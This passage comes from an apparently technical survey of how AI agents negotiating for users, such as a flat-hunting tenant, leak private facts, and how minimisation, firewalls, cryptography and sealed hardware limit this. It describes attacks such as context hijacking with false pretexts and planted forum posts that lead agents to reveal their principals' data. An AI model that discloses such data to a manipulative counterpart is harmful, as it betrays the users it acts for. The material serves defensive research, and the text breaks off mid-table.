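The last column is the best evidence that the models learned something general, because PrivacyLens has much longer contexts than the training examples and people checked its norms. Llama did not improve there. It already leaked little before training, but this may be partly because it failed to do the task, since it scored only 1.05 out of 3 for helpfulness. Training did not make Mistral less helpful: its score was 1.78 before and 1.84 after. Merely instructing Mistral to reason about norms reduced its leakage to 28.8% but also lowered its helpfulness to 1.17.

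These are small models, and three of the four still leaked in about a third of PrivacyLens cases. *It Takes Two* (Park, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) describes even frontier models as unreliable when they decide what to disclose. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training for helpfulness, even when it looks harmless, can damage a model's ability to judge what is appropriate to disclose. A model trained this way may volunteer details of an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

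### Secrets that propriety doesn't protect

Even with better training on norms, an agent could still disclose Alice's limit. Letting agents often ask applicants for their budget, and an applicant who answers "up to $3,000" has done nothing improper. At least one norm allows the disclosure and none obviously forbids it, so the rule above counts it as appropriate. An agent that follows the norms perfectly could therefore cost Alice $290 a month compared with an even split. The limit is secret because the landlord could profit from knowing it, and none of the three norms in Lan's training data concerns bargaining advantage. Proportionality comes closest, since the landlord can draw up a contract without knowing the limit, but the landlord's agent can reply that it needs the figure to decide which flats to show her.

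Defenders can answer that this describes the wrong flow, because acting for someone else is a setting with its own norms. Alice may tell the landlord her limit, but the sender here is her agent, which received the number on the understanding that it would use it for her benefit. A human agent who told the seller a buyer's maximum would break a professional norm, even though the buyer could properly have disclosed it.

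This reply seems right, and it would also cover the end of Alice's lease. But it supports only a rule against stating the limit without permission. Social norms don't settle questions of strategy, such as whether bids of $2,500, $2,750 and $2,875 reveal too much, or whether hinting that $2,900 is near the limit would help close the deal.

### Whose norms

People also disagree about which disclosures are proper. Some would say a landlord is entitled to know a baby is coming, because it affects who will live in the flat, while others would say it is none of the landlord's business.

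Mireshghallah and colleagues tried to allow for such disagreement in CIMemories, which tests assistants that remember facts about their users. The test has ten invented users, with an average of 147 recorded facts each, and tasks such as writing to a landlord or an employer. GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task as each of three characters drawn from Alan Westin's privacy surveys: a "fundamentalist", a "pragmatist" and someone "unconcerned". It did this ten times per character, and the researchers combined the labels using weights from the surveys.

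They then scored only the cases in which every label agreed, to concentrate on clear violations. The weights therefore do not affect the scores, since a unanimous label stays the same under any weighting. (The dialogue version of the benchmark, in *Loose Lips*, does use the weighted labels.) Such a test might well exclude Alice's pregnancy, although an agent most needs judgement on contested facts.

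Models did badly even on the uncontested cases. Over five drafts of every task, GPT-4o revealed 14.8% of the facts at least once where it should not have, and Qwen-3 32B revealed 69.1%. GPT-4o leaked less, but it also shared only 44% of the facts its tasks needed. GPT-5's leak rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when it wrote five drafts of each. Because a fact counts as leaked if it appears in any draft, a 5% risk per draft becomes 23% over five. That is a severe test for a single email but a reasonable one for a negotiation, where the counterpart can remember every message.

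The errors often involved details. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts it needed, but also 14.3% of those it didn't need. Disagreement about norms can't explain such failures, because the test excludes disputed cases.

Defenders can deal with some of the disagreement by asking people for their judgements instead of simulating them with a model. *PrivacyAlign* collects human judgements of agents' messages and recruits extra annotators when there is no clear majority. Many norms are widely shared. In *CI-Work*, people agreed with the labels for workplace information 82.5% to 95% of the time. Norms may be less widely shared across countries, and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues made all their invented users US residents partly to narrow the range of norms.

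Ghalebikesabi and colleagues note that contextual integrity concerns widely accepted norms rather than personal preferences, yet Alice may be happy for everyone to know about the baby. The theory can accommodate this by treating consent as a term of transmission. Lan similarly suggests adding rules for particular users or organisations. The agent would then follow Alice's wishes where she has stated them and common norms otherwise.

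### When general terms reveal more

An agent that knows a fact is sensitive still has to decide how to discuss related matters without revealing it. Wang and Jiang (2026) tested this with AgentSocialBench, a set of 352 scenarios. In 250 of them, the exchange has two sides, such as when two users' agents arrange a joint workout and one user wants to hide a heart condition. The rest involve group chats, coordinators or competitors. Eight models played the agents, and six of them also did so in the group scenarios.

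Each agent received one of three sets of instructions. The loosest told it to share whatever was relevant and useful. The middle set listed what the agent must not share and gave acceptable general phrases. The strictest added limits based on sensitivity, a table of replacements (a diagnosis becomes "has some health considerations") and a checklist to complete before sharing anything. Claude Opus 4.6 then graded each private item as not leaked, partly leaked or fully leaked.

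In the two-sided scenarios, the share of items leaked partly or fully fell from 36% under the loosest instructions to 32% under the strictest. In the group scenarios, it rose from 11% to 13%. Individual items changed more than these totals suggest, and in both directions. Of the items that agents fully revealed under the loosest instructions, 77% to 93% were leaked only partly or not at all under the strictest, depending on the category. But 10% to 20% of the items that agents had not mentioned became partial leaks.

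Wang and Jiang call this the *abstraction paradox*. An agent that would have said nothing about a user's diet now has an approved phrase for it, and says that the user "has some health considerations that affect meal choices". Total leakage fell where agents had been leaking a lot, mainly when one user's own agents passed information between areas such as health and social life. It rose where agents had been leaking fairly little, including when different users' agents dealt with each other, the situation closest to Alice's.

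Several features of the experiment affect how far this result can be trusted. The loosest instructions encouraged sharing, so comparing against them probably exaggerates how much the stricter ones helped. The encouragement also makes the paradox more striking, because the agents withheld those items despite it. However, Wang and Jiang did not repeat the runs, and some items would probably have changed category by chance. The judge also did not see the list of approved phrases, so it could count permitted statements as leaks. Even an approved phrase may do harm, since a landlord who hears "health considerations" learns that health is a factor.

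A defender of norms can reply that the agents learned the wrong kind of abstraction. "Two bedrooms" states Alice's need, while "She has a private health matter and would like a second bedroom" adds a vague reason that nobody asked for. An agent that understood the norms well would see that a landlord needs only the request. Wang and Jiang suggest telling agents not to mention some topics at all, but they did not test this and warn that it could hurt tasks that need the information.

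The competitive scenarios give the view some support. Agents competing for a job on behalf of candidates leaked 8% to 10% of their own users' private items under the loosest instructions, compared with 16% to 30% in group chats. Wang and Jiang conclude that competition makes agents more guarded. However, the competing agents' basic instructions also warned them that rivals might try to extract private information and told them not to share it, which may partly explain the lower leakage.

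### When other agents disclose first

An agent that learns what is normal from its surroundings may also pick up bad habits there. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated 25 days on a forum modelled on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The 2,533 agents ran on three sizes of GPT-5. Each agent had an invented human principal with about 97 recorded facts, and could read, post, reply and vote in 124 communities. The agents wrote about 111,000 posts and replies, and another model checked each one for facts about its author's principal.

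Replies leaked information 12.8% of the time when the previous reply in the thread had leaked something, and 1.6% of the time when it hadn't. Priyanshu and colleagues call this eightfold difference social contagion, though their introduction puts it at 5.1 times without explaining the discrepancy. They attribute the effect to agents coming to treat disclosure as normal after seeing others disclose.

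The figures also fit the simpler explanation that leaks tend to occur in communities where people expect personal details. More than 16% of items leaked in the community for introductions, compared with under 2% in some technical communities, so leaks would follow leaks even if no agent influenced another. Comparing replies within the same community would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper does not report this.

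In a second experiment, Priyanshu and colleagues placed single agents, from seven models, in a frozen copy of the forum. They planted posts in which fictitious agents chatted about their humans, in none, one, three, five or all of the communities, and used artificial votes to push those posts to the top. Across 7,000 runs, many agents leaked heavily, and telling them to keep private information private reduced the leaks without ending them. But the paper does not break the results down by the number of planted posts, which could have shown whether the posts caused more disclosure. Priyanshu and colleagues also treat their leak counts as an upper bound, because the judge only approximates contextual integrity.

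Contagion remains plausible, and it would matter in a negotiation. The landlord's agent could try to draw private information from Alice's agent by confiding, truthfully or not, that the owner is going through a divorce and wants a quick decision.

Defenders can say that an agent swayed in this way has misapplied the theory. The norms for disclosing Alice's pregnancy come from the setting in which she shared it, and a stranger's openness about a divorce doesn't change them. In practice, it is hard to keep the agent's judgement tied to that setting during a long conversation. One option is to limit what the agent retrieves from memory to the facts judged necessary for the task. *HEAMS* (2026) tested such a restriction on 729 tasks. For one memory system, it reduced the share of scenarios with a leak from 57.6% to 31.8%, while the share of permitted facts that reached the answer fell from 63%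 to 57%. Alice's agent would still have to judge what a landlord needs to know, but it could not leak a fact it had not retrieved.

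## Keeping private facts away from the agent that talks

On the second view, the agent that talks to the landlord should receive only the facts its task needs, a rule known in privacy law and engineering as *data minimisation*. If that agent has never seen the flatmate's credit record, it cannot reveal the record, whatever the landlord's agent asks, and Alice does not have to trust it to keep the record private.

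The best argument for this view is that agents that rely on norms can be deceived. Such an agent will disclose Alice's pregnancy in some settings, so a dishonest counterpart only has to convince it that this is one of them. A landlord's agent could plausibly claim that the building's insurer needs health details for every occupant. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) calls this *context hijacking*. In one of its examples, a restaurant asks for a customer's age, claiming that aliens have invaded. When such stories accompanied the questions, an agent running on Google's Gemini Ultra withheld 45% of private facts, down from 94%.

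### Choosing the facts before the talks

AirGapAgent divides the work between two language models. Alice first describes the task. One model, the *minimiser*, then goes through her profile field by field, decides which facts are appropriate to share for the task, and copies those into a shorter profile. The other model receives only the shorter profile and talks to the counterpart. Nothing the counterpart writes reaches the minimiser, so a counterpart that lies can extract at most what the shorter profile contains. If the counterpart asks for anything else, the request goes to Alice, who can approve or refuse it.

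Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design on invented users and tasks such as booking a table or answering a recruiter. On the clearer cases, the Gemini agent under attack withheld 96.7% of private facts with the minimiser and 45.2% without it. But the minimiser also lowered the share of proper questions the agent answered correctly, from 98.2% to 87.3%. Gemini Ultra had labelled which disclosures were proper, which favours an agent built on it. With GPT-4, the minimiser raised the share of private facts withheld under attack from 31.4% to 86.8%.

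The protection depends on how precisely the user describes the task. When the minimiser was given only the general domain, such as health care, the share of private facts it withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without hijacking. The test was also easier than a negotiation, because each profile was a list of labelled facts and the counterpart asked only one question.

### Filtering both sides of the conversation

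Alice's files can mix private facts with facts the agent needs. If the email with her moving date also mentions her pregnancy, a filter that passes or blocks whole items must either reveal the pregnancy to the agent or withhold the date.

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, deal with this by rewriting the data. Their design has two filters, one on each side of the user's assistant:

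- The *data abstraction firewall* sits between the user's files and the assistant. A language model rewrites whatever the assistant retrieves, following rules for the domain, so that a home address becomes "Paris area" and a passport number disappears. It sees neither the counterpart's messages nor the assistant's query, so the counterpart cannot influence it.
- The *language converter firewall* sits between the counterpart and the assistant. A language model turns each incoming message into a form with fixed fields, and an ordinary program deletes anything the form does not allow. In one example, a travel agent asks for the user's employer and promises corporate discounts. The form has no field for either, so the assistant never sees them.

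Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the rules for each domain after reading sample conversations. Abdelnabi and colleagues then ran attacks from the CONVERSE benchmark. Across travel, property and insurance, the firewalls cut the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 84.7% to 10.2%. The share of required tasks covered by its plans also fell, from 96.6% to 91.5%. They also tested each firewall separately, but only for travel.

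| Protection for GPT-5 | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Required parts of the trip planned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 96.6% |
| Abstraction only | 29.3% | 98.8% |
| Conversion only | 20.7% | 95.6% |
| Both | 7.8% | 95.6% |

The converter withholds none of the user's data from the assistant, yet on its own it did at least as well as abstraction alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from removing persuasive or irrelevant questions rather than from withholding data from the assistant.

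Abdelnabi and colleagues also adapted AirGapAgent's pass-or-block filter to the travel tasks. Privacy attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time with this filter, compared with 5.5% with both firewalls. The comparison is uneven because the adapted AirGapAgent did not filter incoming messages. Abstraction alone is a closer equivalent, and its attack success rate was still much lower, at 29.3%.

Most of the remaining leaks gave too much detail, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" where the benchmark allowed only "high-risk adventure activities". Several vague facts can also combine to reveal something that none of them reveals alone, and the abstraction firewall does not calculate that risk. For example, a landlord who hears "one tenant", "two bedrooms" and "near a nursery" can probably infer that the tenant is a single parent with a young child.

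The same approach works for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each element on the screen for how sensitive it is and how much the task needs it. A program on the user's device then keeps, generalises or removes each element before the screen's contents reach a remote model.

### Agents that fetch more than they need

These designs put something between the agent and the files. Many agents instead search the files themselves and often collect far more than the task requires.

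Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyPeek*, measured this with 1,182 ordinary tasks and no attacker. Before testing any model, they defined the minimum information each task needed and made sure an agent could finish with only that. In one task, an agent needs two laboratory results and can request either those two fields or the whole patient record, which includes a national identity number and a home address.

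All ten agents fetched some data they didn't need, in anywhere from 6.8% of tasks for a small Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks tended to do this more often, but GPT-5.1 completed almost as many as Claude Sonnet 4 (85.7% against 86.5%) and fetched unneeded data in only 20.6%. An agent can therefore complete most tasks without fetching unneeded data as often as Claude Sonnet 4 did. Adding a privacy instruction lowered GPT-5.1's rate to 11.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48.2% to 36.5%. Zhang and colleagues recommend restricting the tools themselves, for example by using databases that return only approved fields.

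A fetched fact leaks only when the agent discloses it to an outsider. To test for this, the researchers followed each task with a question aimed at a protected fact. In cases where the agent had fetched something unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed a protected fact about 88% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 79% of the time. One group of tasks tested whether agents would retrieve evidence that supports a sensitive inference, such as a list of purchases that points to a pregnancy. Alice's agent could learn of her pregnancy in the same way while looking through her bank statements for proof of income.

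### What agents tell one another

Suppose Alice uses one agent to search her mail and another to negotiate. The negotiator then knows only what the mail agent passes on, but the mail agent may forward whole emails.

*AgentLeak* measured how often agents leaked private information in 1,000 scenarios from health care, finance, law and corporate work. A coordinator and a worker agent shared each task. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three. Over 4,979 runs with five models from 2024, the final output contained information it shouldn't have in 27.2% of runs, the messages between agents in 68.8%, and their shared memory in 46.7%. In 41.7% of runs, only the internal channels leaked. The rate in messages was 69.3% in runs without any attack, which suggests that the agents ordinarily overshared, although the paper's discussion partly attributes the high rate to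 attacks.

What matters most to Alice is whether internal oversharing makes a leak to the landlord more likely, and the evidence for that is weaker. In a smaller trial of 120 scenarios, a filter on messages and memory cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, but external leakage barely changed, from 8.2% to 8.1%. The filter also lowered task success from 78.6% to 73.9%. A single agent doing all the work leaked more in its final output (43.2%) than the pair did. Dividing the work may therefore help even when the agents overshare with each other, although anyone who later reads the logs or takes over an agent could still see the extra copies of private facts.

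In *MNC* (Minimum-Necessary Communication), Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to control these internal messages. Each message carries a contract that states its purpose, recipient and permitted fields, how long it stays valid, where it may go next and whether an agent may store it in memory. The application's developer supplies a list of possible messages, from a full explanation to a bare result. The system discards those that break the contract or would not let the recipient do its job, then sends the remaining one with the lowest estimated risk. A monitor checks every later attempt to forward, log, store or retrieve it. Alice's mail agent might send only "available from the start of next month", with a contract that limits its use to this negotiation and forbids storing it.

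To measure leakage, Xu and colleagues had five programs guess a private fact, first from the public output alone and then with the internal messages as well:

excess leakage = accuracy with internal messages − accuracy with public output alone

They ran 200 MAGPIE scenarios on each of three small models. With unrestricted sharing, the most successful program gained 32.6 percentage points from the internal messages. With MNC, it gained only 3.5 points, and task success rose from 37.3% to 56.7%. The gain was also 3.5 points with a simpler system that sent only short result messages, so brevity explains much of the improvement in privacy. The contracts matter more for controlling how messages are used later. When the researchers kept the text of a message the same, a system that only rewrote messages permitted 99.9% of forbidden later uses, while MNC permitted 0.4%. However, the monitor covers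 only the channels it controls, so it could not stop the landlord's agent from storing or forwarding what it had received.

Some tasks need evidence drawn from the private facts. In 400 such cases, MNC reduced forbidden disclosures from 58.4% to 4.2%, but task success fell from 86.5% to 68.4%. Success rose back to 80.4% when the system could pass the private calculation to a trusted broker that returned only an authorised result. Sealed hardware might serve as that broker.

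### Questions nobody expected

Negotiations also raise questions that no one foresaw. The landlord's agent may ask whether Alice would take a fourth-floor flat in a building without a lift. Her agent hasn't been told about the pregnancy, so it might agree to a flat that would suit her badly.

AirGapAgent would send requests for missing information to Alice. This works if the requests are rare, but if they are frequent she may start approving them reflexively, as Meta's executives feared. In this case, the agent might not realise that it should ask. A model with full access to her files could answer for her, but it would have to read the landlord's question and the reasons given for it, so a false story could again trick a model into revealing private facts. The abstraction firewall avoids that risk by applying fixed rules without seeing the question, but it therefore cannot make an exception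 when the question is a good one.

### Bargaining without the limit

Alice's limit is harder still to keep from her agent, because without a figure the agent cannot tell a good rent from one she can't afford. Test designers therefore usually give the agent the number and tell it to keep the number secret. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) has a sample briefing for an agent selling a used Honda, which gives the owner's minimum as $12,000 and includes an order not to reveal it. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, found that 17 open-weight models disclosed such a limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model.

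Liu's benchmark also suggests a compromise. Each agent may accept offers alone up to one threshold, and must ask its principal about offers between that threshold and the principal's limit. Liu's agents know both numbers, but Alice could tell her agent only the first. She might let it accept any rent up to $2,800 and have it ask her about anything higher, so it could never tell the landlord that her limit is $3,000.

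A landlord who learns the lower figure could still hold out for $2,800. In Liu's tests, agents stated their first threshold in up to 20% of negotiations, and the counterpart exploited it. Alice's answers can also reveal her actual limit. Suppose the landlord's agent starts at $3,200 and comes down by $50 at a time, and Alice approves the first rent she can afford. She will sign at $3,000, and the landlord will get the entire $600 that the two sides had to divide, even though her agent never knew her limit. To prevent this, she would have to refuse rents she could accept, which means doing the hard part of the bargaining herself.

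Replacing the limit with a range does not reliably help either. In one example from the firewall tests, a buyer has a $450,000 budget and the seller's agent pushes a $485,000 house. The assistant refuses and asks for something in the range "$400-450K". Abdelnabi and colleagues count this as a success because the assistant kept to the budget, but the top of the range is the buyer's limit.

### Which facts the approach protects

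The travel tests suggest that the less relevant a fact is to the task, the easier it is to protect. With both firewalls, attacks on facts unrelated to the task never succeeded. They succeeded 4.2% of the time for facts that were related but private, and 23.8% of the time for facts that the task needed in some form.

The flatmate's credit record is the easiest of Alice's facts to withhold from her agent, which can negotiate the whole tenancy without it. She can also withhold the pregnancy by giving the agent only "two bedrooms" and her other practical requirements, although the landlord may still guess the reason. The end of her lease is harder to withhold. A moving date is enough for the contract, but an agent that doesn't know she has only three weeks may hold out for a lower rent until she has nowhere to live. Her agent needs the deadline, like her limit, to judge when to settle, but the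 landlord could exploit either fact.

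## Computing the deal without showing the inputs

To bargain well, Alice's agent needs to know her $3,000 limit and the landlord's agent needs to know the $2,400 floor. But neither agent needs the other's figure. They only need to know whether a deal is possible and, if so, at what rent. Cryptographic methods let two parties work this out together while each keeps its own figure hidden. The third view is that agents should negotiate through these methods as far as they can.

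A cryptographic protocol lets Alice's software use her real limit while sending the landlord's side only messages that look like random numbers. Alice can enter the limit directly into the program that runs the protocol, so the language model that chats with the landlord's agent never receives it. Keeping the limit secret then depends on mathematical problems that cryptographers assume are too hard to solve, instead of relying on the model not to reveal it.

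*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) starts from the best-known problem of this kind, which Andrew Yao tackled in 1982. Two millionaires want to find out who is richer without telling each other how much they have. If Alice's limit and the landlord's floor replace the two fortunes, the answer shows whether any rent suits both sides. *Secure multi-party computation* is cryptography that lets parties compute a joint result while showing each other only that result.

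### Matching two calendars

A viewing is a simpler case than a rent. Suppose the agents are considering five hours.

| | Tue 3 pm | Wed 10 am | Wed 4 pm | Thu 2 pm | Fri 11 am |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | free | busy | free | free | busy |
| Landlord | busy | free | free | free | busy |
| Both free? | no | no | yes | yes | no |

Each answer is "yes" only if both people are free, which engineers call an AND gate. A common method for two parties is a *garbled circuit*. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate it with two companies that want to know how many of their target age groups overlap. For Tuesday at 3 pm, the agents could use it as follows:

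1. The landlord's agent makes up four random keys, which stand for "Alice is free", "Alice is busy", "the landlord is free" and "the landlord is busy".
2. It writes out the four possible combinations and locks the answer to each with the two matching keys. It shuffles the locked answers and sends them to Alice's agent.
3. It also sends the key for the landlord's actual state, which is busy. To Alice's agent this is only a random number, and it could stand for either state.
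4. Alice's agent collects the key for "Alice is free" by *oblivious transfer*, a protocol in which the receiver picks one of two items and sees only that one, while the sender never learns which one it picked.
5. With these two keys, Alice's agent can open only one of the four answers. It reads "no" and passes the answer on.

Alice still learns something from the answer. She is free on Tuesday at 3 pm, so a "no" means that the landlord is busy. She is busy on Wednesday at 10 am, so the answer would be "no" whether or not the landlord was free. If the agents check all five hours, each side learns whether the other is free during its own three free hours. With a starting belief of 0.5, the simple VPS formula gives each side a score of 1.5, although booking one viewing requires only 0.5. The agents could reveal less by having the circuit return just one randomly chosen hour when both sides are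 free.

### Comparing the limit with the floor

Larger calculations chain many gates together. To compare two rents, a circuit can write both in binary and look for the first digit from the left at which they differ. Alice's limit of 3,000 is 101110111000, and the landlord's floor of 2,400 is 100101100000. The third digit is 1 in Alice's number and 0 in the landlord's, so her limit is higher. Every intermediate result stays locked, and the agents see only the final "yes". They don't learn which digit decided the comparison, because that would give them a rough idea of the gap.

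Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, put a check like this at the start of each negotiation. Their agents run on the user's own device and use a different technique, a form of encryption that allows arithmetic on numbers without decrypting them. The check takes 120 ms on a fast device, and the agents stop if the ranges don't overlap. Without it, the success rate fell by 8 percentage points because agents wasted time on negotiations that could not succeed. Roy and Singh tested the system in controlled scenarios based on public insurance and shipping data, not in real deals.

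After a "yes," Alice and the landlord still have the whole $600 range to divide. They can bargain openly or let a protocol calculate the rent as well.

### Splitting numbers between servers

When a calculation adds up figures from many parties, it is often simpler to use *secret sharing*, which splits each figure into random-looking pieces and sends the pieces to different servers. *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi, 2025) gives a small example in which numbers wrap around at 13, as a clock wraps around at 12.

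| | Piece for server 1 | Piece for server 2 | Both pieces together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First secret (7) | 9 | 11 | 20, which wraps to 7 |
| Second secret (5) | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Sum | 13, which wraps to 0 | 12 | 12 |

Each server adds the pieces it holds, and the two results combine to give 12. The owner of the 7 chose the 9 at random, so server 1 learns nothing about the 7 from it. Server 2 likewise learns nothing from the 11. But if the servers pool their pieces, they can recover both secrets.

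Danish sugar-beet growers used secret sharing in January 2008, in the first large practical application of secure multi-party computation. About 1,200 farmers bid to buy or sell the right to deliver beets to Danisco, the country's only sugar processor. Danisco would have learned from the bids how profitable beets were for each farmer, and could have used this in later contract talks. The system therefore split each bid among three servers, run by Danisco, the growers' association and the researchers who had built the system, so that Danisco could take part in the calculation without being able to read the bids. The servers added up supply and demand at each possible price and revealed the price at which the two met.

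An auction of one kind of contract needs only one price. A lease also involves a deposit, a length of stay, furniture and repairs, and a tenant may accept one worse term in return for a better one. Sakuma and colleagues study a simplified version of such negotiations, in which agents choose items to include in an agreement, up to a total capacity. Each agent has a private value for every item. The protocol starts with a random agreement and adds or removes one item at a time. It usually keeps a change only if it increases the agents' total value, but sometimes accepts a worse agreement to avoid getting stuck.

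An earlier protocol by Fujita, Ito and Klein hid each agent's values but let everyone see the proposals and which ones replaced the current agreement. An observer could infer preferences from that history. Sakuma and colleagues hide the history too and reveal only the final agreement and its total value. They ran their protocol with all the parties as processes on one laptop, without a real network. With 17 agents, it exchanged about 2.3 terabytes of data and took 10,659 seconds (nearly three hours), compared with 677 seconds for the less private version.

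Their breakdown of the running time shows how the cost grew. Totals leave out setup and some waiting.

| Agents | All timed steps | Generating random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 s | 20 s |
| 4 | 140 s | 40 s |
| 8 | 500 s | 142 s |
| 16 | 7,527 s | 5,276 s |

Sakuma and colleagues estimate that running time grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. By that estimate, 16 agents should take four times as long as 8, but in the table they take fifteen times as long. Most of the increase comes from generating random numbers, so a laptop limitation might be partly responsible. Two agents take about a minute, which would be acceptable for negotiating a lease, but a real network would add delays.

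This protocol also relies on Sakuma and colleagues' assumption that the mediators follow the rules. The two mediators that hold the pieces could collude to recover every agent's values.

### Proving a fact without showing it

A landlord may also want to check that Alice can afford the rent. Many require an income of at least three times the rent and ask for payslips, which show the exact salary, the employer and perhaps maternity pay. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, Alice could prove that her income is high enough without revealing anything else about it.

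Suppose the rent under discussion is $2,800, so Alice needs to earn $8,400 a month, and she earns $10,200. Her agent first sends a *commitment*, a number calculated from her income and a random value. The commitment hides her income, and she cannot find another income that fits the same number. The landlord's agent can subtract $8,400 from the commitment without learning her income, which produces a commitment to the difference, $1,800. Alice's agent then proves that the hidden difference is between zero and about 4.3 billion. If she earned too little, the subtraction would wrap around to a number far above that range, and her agent could not produce a valid proof.

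In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a gateway that lets agents exchange zero-knowledge proofs. In its test case, a trading agent proves that a client's order is within a $10 million cap without revealing that the order is for $7.35 million. One range proof took 6.2 ms to produce and 1.0 ms to check, and was 608 bytes long. Proving that a number is within a cap takes two range proofs, because the prover must also show that the number isn't negative, but even two proofs would add negligible time and data to a negotiation.

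Gopalakrishna notes that these figures come from running code, while the proof times for an earlier proposal, the Aegis Protocol, came from a simulation. The gateway also ties each proof to a single request, and in tests it rejected proofs that had been altered or reused for another order. An observer can still see which kind of proof an agent requests and how often, so a burst of income checks, for example, would suggest that Alice is looking for a flat.

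Roy and Singh's agents attach a zero-knowledge proof to every offer to show that it lies within the sender's private range. Each proof takes 80 ms to generate on a fast device. If Alice's agent bids $2,750, the landlord's agent can verify that the bid is within the range her agent entered, but the proof doesn't reveal her $3,000 limit.

The bids remain visible, however, so Alice's raises, each half the size of the last, would still point to $3,000. Roy and Singh acknowledge that quick replies and shrinking concessions can reveal a reservation price, and suggest randising both. They report that their system exposes 94% less data than one that processes everything in the cloud, but this figure excludes what a counterpart could infer from the agents' behaviour.

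A valid proof can also rest on false data. If Alice falsely enters an income of $10,200, her agent can still prove that the number exceeds $8,400. Gopalakrishna considers this a more serious limitation than the computation the proofs require. One solution is for whoever holds the original record, such as Alice's bank, to generate the proof or sign the figure. Gopalakrishna also designed a version in which secure hardware certifies the program that read the figure, but tested it only with a mock-up of the hardware.

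Even real hardware would not make the figure correct. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trusted computer can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. The landlord would still have to trust Alice's bank, as with a paper statement.

### A neutral mediator

Comparisons and sums are easy to turn into circuits, but a question like "Would this flat suit Alice?" is not, because the answer depends on emails, appointments and preferences that no one has put into a fixed form. A language model could answer it after reading her files. Cryptography can in principle run a model on hidden data, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites reported times of hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one), so a hundred-word reply would take many hours.

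Shumailov and colleagues propose using the model as a neutral third party instead. Both sides agree beforehand on the model, its instructions, the inputs it may read and the outputs it may produce. For the millionaires' problem, the model receives two numbers and can answer only "first" or "second". In another example, a landlord wants to know whether a business tenant has damaged the premises, but the tenant doesn't want the landlord to watch its staff. A model reviews the day's camera recordings and reports only if it finds severe damage.

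Such a mediator would read Alice's files and the landlord's list of ten flats, and could output only the numbers of the flats that suit her. Because she is pregnant and the building has no lift, the mediator could reject the fourth-floor flat that her poorly informed agent might have accepted, without telling anyone the reason.

This arrangement requires considerable trust in the mediator. Shumailov and colleagues require that the model keep no memory of what it reads, that data leave only through the agreed output, and that both sides consider the model capable and fair. They did not build this design, but they did test whether a 2024 model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, could check if neighbouring points in a network have different colours, an exact problem that cryptography handles well. It was right only 35% of the time, though it was better at writing code to do the check. Current models would probably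 do better, but ordinary software is still the natural choice for an exact comparison such as $3,000 against $2,400.

### Sealing the mediator in hardware

If the landlord's agency runs the mediator, Alice needs a reason to believe that the agency can't read her files. A *trusted execution environment* is an area of a processor whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. In *remote attestation*, the processor signs a fingerprint of the program running there, using a key certified by the manufacturer. Alice's software can check that the fingerprint matches the agreed mediator before it sends anything.

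Sealed hardware is much faster than the cryptographic alternatives. Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which it slowed models by less than 7%. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, estimate that secure multi-party computation and similar methods slow models by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They consider parts of the hardware ready for limited use, but found no established framework that protects an agent's model, memory, tools and messages together.

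Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) argue in *NDAI Agreements* that sealed mediation could enable deals that would otherwise never happen. An inventor has to describe an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the description has less reason to pay. In their economic model, the inventor therefore keeps the idea secret and makes no sale. They propose that the two sides' agents bargain inside sealed hardware that deletes everything if the agents fail to agree.

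Suppose an invention would be worth $1 million with the buyer's investment and $400,000 without it. In the model, the agents divide the additional $600,000 equally, which gives the inventor $700,000 and the buyer $300,000.

Stephenson and colleagues also allow for dishonest hardware providers. The parties can split a secret between several providers' machines so that *k* providers would have to collude to read it. If *p* is the chance of detecting each provider's breach and *C* is the penalty for a provider that gets caught, the most valuable secret the arrangement can protect is worth

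Φ = *k* × *C* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) ÷ (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 50% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, the ceiling is $1 million for one provider and $21 million for three. Alice's limit is worth at most $3,480 to the landlord over a one-year lease, far below either figure. The formula is less useful for the pregnancy because it compares the penalty with what a thief would gain, and the harm to Alice could be much larger than anyone's gain.

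Sealed hardware also doesn't stop a model from putting a secret in its answer. Duddu and He train the model to resist attempts to extract secrets, and a second model checks each answer and rewrites it if necessary. They also pad every answer to the same length, because the time a model takes can reveal how much it wrote.

Duddu and He built the system on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, and report negligible leakage. They tested it on tasks such as answering questions about public documents, with a list of the sensitive items supplied in advance. A negotiation has no complete list of this kind, and hints in free text are as hard for a model to judge as for any other judge. Restricting the mediator to flat numbers avoids most of that difficulty.

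Agents also need to know when they are in a secure environment. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models act for an inventor and answer a buyer's question about the invention. A judge scored each answer from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

| What the agent's context contained | Average disclosure |
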